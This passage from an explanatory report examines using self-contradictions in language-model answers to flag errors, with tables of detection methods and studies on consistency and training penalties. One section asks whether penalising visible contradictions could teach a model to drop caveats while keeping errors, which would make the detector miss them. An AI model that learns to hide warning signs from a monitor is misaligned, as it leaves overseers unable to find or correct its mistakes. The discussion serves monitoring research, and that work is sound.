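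| Asking the model whether its answer is right | One more query | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| The model's stated confidence | One more query | 0.67 | Not tested |
| Asking again from the trace | The trace, token probabilities and marked examples | Not tested | 0.83 |
| The same, plus uncertainty across the trace | The trace, token probabilities and marked examples | Not tested | 0.89 |
| Probe | Internal activations and marked examples | 0.95 | Not tested |

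A conflict detector needs only the text of one answer, so an outsider can use it on a closed product. It also identifies the specific fact in dispute, while a low score from any of the other methods shows only that something may be wrong.

Counting hedges is a poor substitute for reading them. Althoubi found that the number of words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted errors for one model with an AUC of 0.81. Controlling for response length reduced the AUC to 0.47, so the count mostly reflected length. Conflict detectors could have the same problem, since longer answers have more statements that can clash. A fair test would compare them with length alone at predicting errors.

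### Errors that leave no conflict

A wrong answer can be coherent, as the grant answer would be without its note about the closing date. If the model's training data ended before the scheme closed, the model would have no basis for that note, and a conflict detector would find no conflict.

*TRACE* (2026), which scores how well a model constructs its arguments, lists several kinds of wrong answer that still score highly. The argument may start from a false premise, answer a misread question or rely on outdated information, or the model may reason correctly and then choose the wrong answer. The last kind does contain a conflict, so a high score for structure doesn't rule out a conflict.

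Reasoning doesn't always change a wrong initial answer. Shen and Yao compared Qwen3-8B's immediate answers with its answers after reasoning. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model gave the same wrong answer after reasoning 61.9% of the time on MuSR and 26.2% of the time on MMLU-Pro. A monitor that compared the two answers would miss these errors.

Rarely contradicting itself is also a poor reason to choose a model. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether ten models agreed with their own output. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then had to solve its own version. The researchers compared each model's agreement on such tests with how often it repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

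Models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for scores on a medical exam. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, an increase of 0.1 went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. This may be because a model that applies the same mistaken idea when writing and checking an answer will approve its own error.

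This evidence is fairly weak. It comes from only ten models, and the link was barely significant after allowing for the small number (p = 0.036). Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes about that concept. The result also depended heavily on one test, in which the model had to judge an answer supported by incomplete reasons. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that a model that tends to answer yes could look consistent on some of these tests. Their result suggests that a low conflict rate is poor evidence of accuracy, but it does not support preferring inconsistent models.

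### Could training remove the caveat and leave the error?

If developers penalise visible conflicts, a model could learn either to stop making the error or to leave out the caveat. The second outcome would make its answers look better and its errors harder to find. Rewarding consistency improved accuracy in some earlier experiments, so the first outcome is possible.

Wang and colleagues provide the closest evidence on the second. They trained each of two image models once with rewards only for right answers and once with small added penalties for visible faults. The faults were leaked reasoning, repetition, contradiction and reasoning that did not really support the conclusion.

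| Model | Reward | Accuracy | Any visible fault | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Right answers only | 48.05% | 51.55% | 13.83% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | With penalties | 47.30% | 38.47% | 11.01% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Right answers only | 50.57% | 44.33% | 9.91% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | With penalties | 50.71% | 29.98% | 10.85% |

Visible faults became much rarer, but accuracy barely changed, and about half the answers were still wrong. Contradictions specifically became less common in the smaller model and slightly more common in the larger one. The judge's contradiction flags were unreliable.

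Wang and colleagues didn't design the experiment to test whether training removes a warning sign. Wrong answers received a reward of zero with or without faults, so the penalties could lower the reward only for right answers, and any change in the wrong answers would have been a side effect. They also don't report how the faults were divided between right and wrong answers after training. Penalising contradictions in wrong answers too might remove more of the signal, but we can't tell from this experiment how much.

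Suppose that, in the invented example, training reduces the conflict rate from 20% to 5% among wrong headlines and from 2% to 0.5% among right ones, while 100 of the 1,000 headlines remain wrong. Conflicts would still be ten times as common among wrong headlines as among right ones. But the detector would catch only about 4% of the errors, and the share of its flags that were on wrong headlines would fall from 41% to 27%, because its false flags would outnumber the real conflicts it catches. A developer who saw only that there were fewer flags might conclude that the model had improved.

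To check for this, developers could compare accuracy on the same questions before and after training, and count conflicts separately for right and wrong answers. They could also keep the detector used for monitoring out of the reward, so that the model doesn't learn to satisfy that detector.

### What should a flag trigger?

In the invented example, automatically rejecting flagged answers would be wasteful because it would block 21 right headlines to stop about 15 wrong ones. It would be worthwhile only if letting a wrong headline through did at least 1.4 times as much harm as withholding a right one. Checking the 36 flagged answers instead would find one wrong headline for every two or three checks.

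The conflict shows what to check. For the grant answer, it is whether the Harrow Valley scheme is open to new applicants, and the scheme's own website is the best place to look. The checker should correct the advice if the scheme has closed, or the note if it is open. The checker should also confirm that the baker qualifies, because the advice and the note could both be wrong.

Sending the answer back to the same model is a poor alternative. Yuan and colleagues had two small models retry their mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by three percentage points for both. Even when the models retried only the problems they had got wrong, accuracy rose by just one point.

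Other models may be more useful, especially if they don't see the disputed answers. In Shen and Yao's system, when a model's earlier and final answers disagree, three other models solve the question independently. This happened on about 17% of questions and raised average accuracy by 3.05 percentage points for one base model and 2.45 for the other. Some of the gain probably came from using stronger models, since the base models had four and eight billion parameters and the three added models included one with 70 billion.

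Some disputed facts will be impossible to check quickly. Mündler and colleagues could neither verify nor refute 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions using text they found online. The answer should then state the uncertainty, for example by advising the baker to confirm that the scheme is open before filling in the form.

When delay is dangerous, the user should follow the more cautious half of a contradictory response until someone has checked which half is right. If a response calls a patient's carbon dioxide reading a warning sign but recommends an appointment in a day or two, the patient should get urgent medical help, even though the warning may turn out to be wrong.
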